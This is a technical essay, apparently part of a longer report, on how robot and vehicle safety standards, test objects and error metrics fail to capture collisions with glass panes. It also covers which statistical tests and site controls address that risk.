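The three documents on road vehicles prescribe methods rather than test objects. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025, and a second edition is now a registered ISO project. The current edition covers series-production road vehicles, including driverless taxis, with functions from emergency braking to full automation. It apparently doesn't cover delivery robots on the pavement, although its reasoning also applies to them.

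ISO/PAS 8800 extends the approach to AI. Developers set safety requirements for the AI component and its training and test data. For a depth model, these requirements would have to specify which surface's depth the label records at a window, and some datasets leave this unspecified.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues for applying ISO 21448 and the AI standards alongside the fault-based standard. Its case studies concern components rated QM, meaning that ordinary quality management is enough because a malfunction would do little harm. AI perception in such components can still cause dangerous behaviour without a malfunction.

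UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, requires a full safety case and lists many topics for developers to consider. It sets no pass mark for obstacle detection. If a developer leaves glass out of the safety case, a reviewer has to notice the omission.

Industrial trucks have much more concrete rules, but these mainly concern people. ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023) defines the detection equipment as a "system to detect persons in the path of a truck". According to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), which explains the previous edition, a truck must stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person. The detection and braking controls must also reach performance level d, the second highest of five grades of reliability, which means the chance of a dangerous failure is below one in a million per hour. That figure covers only equipment faults,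 so it excludes cases where a working scanner measures the wall behind a pane of glass.

ISO's example of a non-contact detector is a device "responsive to diffuse reflection", the type that IEC 61496-3 covers. These devices detect scattered light, and clean glass returns hardly any. The test pieces in IEC 61496-3 are opaque cylinders, including a very dark one that imitates black clothing.

Older rules for trucks use similar shapes. Norcross, Bostelman and Falco (2015), in *Automated Guided Vehicle Bumper Test Method Development*, describe the two cylinders in the American standard B56.5 and the European EN 1525. One is 20 cm thick and 60 cm long and lies on the floor, and the other is 7 cm thick and 40 cm tall. Neither standard explains these sizes, but the researchers assume that the cylinders represent a torso and a lower leg. ISO 3691-4 has since replaced EN 1525, and the EU harmonised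 the 2023 edition in 2024, as the Belgian research centre Sirris reports. Manufacturers who follow a harmonised standard can presume that their trucks meet the legal requirements it covers. ISO (2023) marked this edition for revision six months after publishing it.

The most mirror-like of these test objects is a square plate of polished steel or aluminium, 50 cm wide, that reflects 88% of the light. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Set of Objects used with A-UGVs* (2022), a list of test objects for driverless ground vehicles, takes the plate and the two cylinders from B56.5. The guide also includes a pallet, a rack, a cart, a table, a ladder, a cable cover, a chair, a drip stand and forklift tines. The plate is a useful test of mirrors if testers also angle it away from the sensor, because a plate that faces a lidar squarely sends back a very strong signal. It can't replace a pane of glass, because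 it hides the wall behind it.

ASTM chose the objects after asking manufacturers, users and researchers what their vehicles most often have to avoid. It defines a standard object as an item "that is not infrastructure". A glass wall or door is part of the building, so the definition excludes it even if robots often run into it. ASTM expects the set to grow.

Robots in public places fall between the current standards. ISO 3691-4 excludes the additional hazards of trucks that work in public zones and refers to ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots. The edition replacing it will also cover service robots in commercial use. Voting on a draft closed in November 2024 (ISO, 2024), and by mid-2026 ISO listed it as a final draft awaiting approval.

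The University of Lincoln's *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025) draws on the 2014 edition and on a navigation standard for service robots. Its obstacles are people, dummies 1.6 to 1.8 m tall, a trolley and cardboard boxes. Testers may add equipment found on the site if they record its size, material and reflectivity. A tester could include a glass door under that rule, but a robot can pass without being tested with one.

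The EU regulation is the broadest on paper. Until it applies, machinery has to meet the older Directive 2006/42/EC. Under the regulation, an autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed zone or detect people, domestic animals and any other obstacle that could create a risk, which plainly includes a glass door. But the regulation doesn't prescribe how to test this detection, so manufacturers will look to standards. In February 2026, Germany's accident insurers published new test principles with the regulation among their legal bases, and these too concern "person detection systems" (DGUV, 2026).

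### Why the average depth error hides the pane

Researchers usually rank depth models by average error. If glass fills 1% of the pixels in a test set, and a model is wrong by 4 m there and by 2 cm everywhere else, the average error is

$$0.01 \times 4 + 0.99 \times 0.02 = 0.0598 \approx 0.06 \text{ m}$$

A model with an average error of 6 cm looks excellent for indoor driving. The table compares it with another that detects the glass but is off by 7 cm everywhere.

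| Measure | Misses the glass | Finds the glass |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 6 cm | 7 cm |
| Median error | 2 cm | 7 cm |
| Pixels within 25 cm of the true depth | 99% | 100% |
| Root-mean-square error | 40 cm | 7 cm |

The dangerous model has the lower average and median errors. Its root-mean-square error is higher, at 40 cm, because that measure weights large errors heavily. But a model that is wrong by 4 m on a distant hedge would get the same 40 cm, so the figure doesn't show whether the error is on glass.

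A test set could realistically have 1% of its pixels on glass. A glass door 2 m away fills about a fifth of a typical depth image, so one image in 20 showing such a door is enough. The average error in those images is about 82 cm, which a developer who looked at them separately would notice at once.

Scores for recognising objects have a related problem. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (Shih, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector with perfect average precision on ten classes of small parts, such as bolts, wrenches and wires. The researchers note that it can handle only the classes it was trained on. Its score is therefore no evidence of how well it would detect a pane of glass.

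### Three measures that would show it

Testers should count missed glass per encounter rather than per image. An encounter could begin when the robot would reach a pane within three seconds if it kept its course. The robot misses the pane if it hasn't started to brake or turn by the last point at which it could still stop. A camera that records 30 images a second produces 90 images in those three seconds, all of the same pane from nearly the same angle. Testers should also report results separately by angle, by the distance of the wall behind the glass and by how clean the pane is, because an average over easy and hard panes would hide failures on the hard ones.

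Measuring false blockage identifies a robot that avoids every pane by stopping at every door frame. The fairest test uses the same frame with and without the pane, and counts how often the robot stops at the open doorway. Tsai reported both false blockages and missed obstacles in the glare trials. The share of map cells marked occupied that were actually free fell from 43.2% with standard mapping to 5.6% with the new system, while the much smaller share of missed obstacles rose slightly, which a single combined accuracy score would have hidden.

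**Stopping distance at glass.** A robot must detect a pane early enough to stop. The robot in the earlier braking example needs 1.43 m to stop, so it would hit a pane that it first detected at 1 m, even though a perception test would count that detection as a success. Testers should therefore measure the gap between the stopped robot and the pane, and report the smallest gap as well as the average.

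Testers could adapt the method in ASTM (2017) to glass. In that method, testers mark a grid on the floor, film the vehicle as a test piece enters its path, and calculate how much kinetic energy the vehicle loses before it reaches the test piece. The test piece usually represents a leg, but a framed pane on a trolley could take its place, with a cardboard wall behind it.

### What a clean record proves

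If a robot misses glass with probability *p* on each approach, and the approaches are independent, the chance of no miss in *n* approaches is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or about e<sup>−*pn*</sup> when *p* is small. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad pn = \ln 20 \approx 3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

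If a robot makes 300 approaches without a miss, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%. After 30 approaches without a miss, the limit is about 10%. One miss in *n* approaches raises the limit from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

The number of runs grows quickly when the tester tests each combination of conditions separately. Three angles, three distances to the wall behind the glass, clean and dirty glass, and day and night make 36 combinations. At 300 approaches each, that is 10,800 runs.

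Repeated runs at the same pane don't count as independent approaches. In Tsai's trials, the share of missed obstacle cells was identical in every run of a given method, which Tsai attributes to fixed reflective surfaces, an unchanging network and a repeated 10 m route. The new system had one collision in 105 runs. If those runs were independent, its collision rate would be below about 4.5%, but runs past the same surfaces are much weaker evidence about a new building. Tsai cautions against reading the results as formal safety certification.

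Companies often report miles instead, as Coco did when it cited more than a million miles after its Chicago crash. The table shows what one miss in a million miles would mean under three assumptions about how often the robots approach glass head-on.

| Head-on approaches to glass | Approaches in a million miles | Estimated miss rate | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100 miles | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
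| One per 1,000 miles | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| One per 10,000 miles | 100 | 1% | 4.7% |

All three rows fit the company's statement equally well, but they imply very different collision rates in other places. In a shopping centre with ten head-on approaches per mile, the first row implies a collision about every 1,000 miles, and the last implies one every 10 miles. The figures describe the robots and their remote operators together, and a software update can change the rate.

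Even a test that counts missed panes can't practically show that a miss rate is low enough. If a fleet approaches glass 1,000 times a day and should hit it no more than once a year, its miss rate must be at most one in 365,000. Showing this takes about 1.1 million approaches without a miss, which is three years of operation for the whole fleet and too many for a test track. A credible safety case therefore has to rely partly on making collisions harmless and keeping robots away from glass.

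### The controls in use

In machine safety, the customary order of preference is to remove the hazard by design, then add protective devices, and only then warn the user. For glass, this puts restricting the robot's area first and a warning in the manual last.

ISO 3691-4 makes the site part of the safety argument. The operator defines zones, prepares them and keeps untrained people out of the restricted ones. A glass partition in a warehouse is on the floor plan, so the operator can fence it off or route trucks away from it. Operators have less control over the doors in a shop or hospital, and almost no control over a city pavement.

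**Slow zones.** The 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4, as extracted by TÜV Rheinland, limits trucks to 0.3 m/s where they drive with their detection of people muted. The same limit would make sense near glass, because a scanner facing a tilted pane is in effect muted and the truck does not detect this.

At that speed a bumper can take over, but only if it reacts at the angle of impact. Norcross and colleagues tested a polycarbonate bumper against the standard cylinders. Its switch worked head-on and at about 30°, but not at larger angles. In side impacts near its mounting, the bumper moved almost 250 mm after first contact before the switch reacted. A robot that hits a glass wall at one of those larger angles could therefore get no useful signal from either its lidar or its bumper. A flat pane may press the bumper differently from a cylinder, which is another reason to test with glass.

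Stickers help people notice glass, and building rules often require them. Official guidance in England puts them 85–100 cm and 140–160 cm above the floor, so a laser scanner that sweeps a horizontal plane 20 cm above the floor misses them. A marking for robots has to be at the sensor's height, scatter infrared light, and run along the whole pane without gaps that look wide enough to drive through. Markings can also interfere with detection, as when stickers suppressed the bright reflection that Hopkins and colleagues' drone used to find glass.

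As with Serve's rule about bus shelters, a map of known glass panes helps however clean the glass is, but it has to be kept up to date. Automatic doors also need a live signal, because the map can't show whether they are open.

**Human monitoring.** Clearpath Robotics' *Safety*, guidance for its driverless outdoor vehicles, requires a trained operator to watch the vehicle at all times in autonomous mode and carry a wireless emergency stop. The software limits it lists include stairs, low obstacles, snow, rain and fog, but not glass. Monitoring worked in Chua and colleagues' trials, where an operator stopped Spot before it reached the wall.

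The margin is small, though. If the operator's reaction time and the radio delay total 1.8 seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 2.7 m before it starts to brake and another 1.1 m while braking. The operator has to act when the robot is almost 4 m from the pane and might still be about to turn.

**Warnings.** Manufacturers of cleaning robots are open about the problem:

- SoftBank Robotics' *The Machine bumped into the glass during its autonomous run* explains that the company's Whiz vacuum may not detect glass or acrylic plates in tight turns. Users should leave enough distance.
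- Xiaomi lists glass walls among the things that its household vacuums occasionally fail to detect, with minor collisions as the result.

A warning to keep a robot away from glass relies on the customer, who may not know what distance is enough. ISO 21448 treats such warnings as a weak defence. It counts switching on an automated system outside the conditions in its manual as misuse, but developers must still address misuse they can reasonably foresee. Although the standard covers road vehicles, a cleaner letting a vacuum robot turn close to a shop window is just as foreseeable.

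### Are these controls enough?

Warnings and site precautions are enough for many robots. A household vacuum that bumps a window does no damage, and Xiaomi's warning fairly describes a small risk. In a warehouse, staff can map every pane, mark it at scanner height and slow the trucks nearby, and none of this depends on a depth model recognising glass. The public record is also somewhat reassuring, since the two known shelter crashes came amid a large number of deliveries and led to no reported injuries. Testing every robot against every kind of glass would cost a lot and might prevent very little harm.

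The argument is much weaker for heavier or faster robots in unprepared places. All of these controls except the bumper and the general speed limit depend on someone knowing where the glass is, and a robot in a new street or lobby finds the glass only by approaching it. A standard about detecting persons in the robot's path also doesn't address injuries from broken glass to people outside that path. And a robot can pass the tests with cylinders, dummies and boxes but detect a clean pane from only one angle. Its maker could then present the results in good faith as evidence of reliable obstacle detection.

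The cheapest improvement would be to add a framed glass pane to the standard test objects, with a wall behind it, and test it at several angles alongside the same frame left empty. Thirty approaches in each condition would be enough to catch a robot that misses angled glass most of the time, but not to prove that a robot is safe. Measurements by Foster and colleagues indicate that a lidar on its own should miss angled glass that often.
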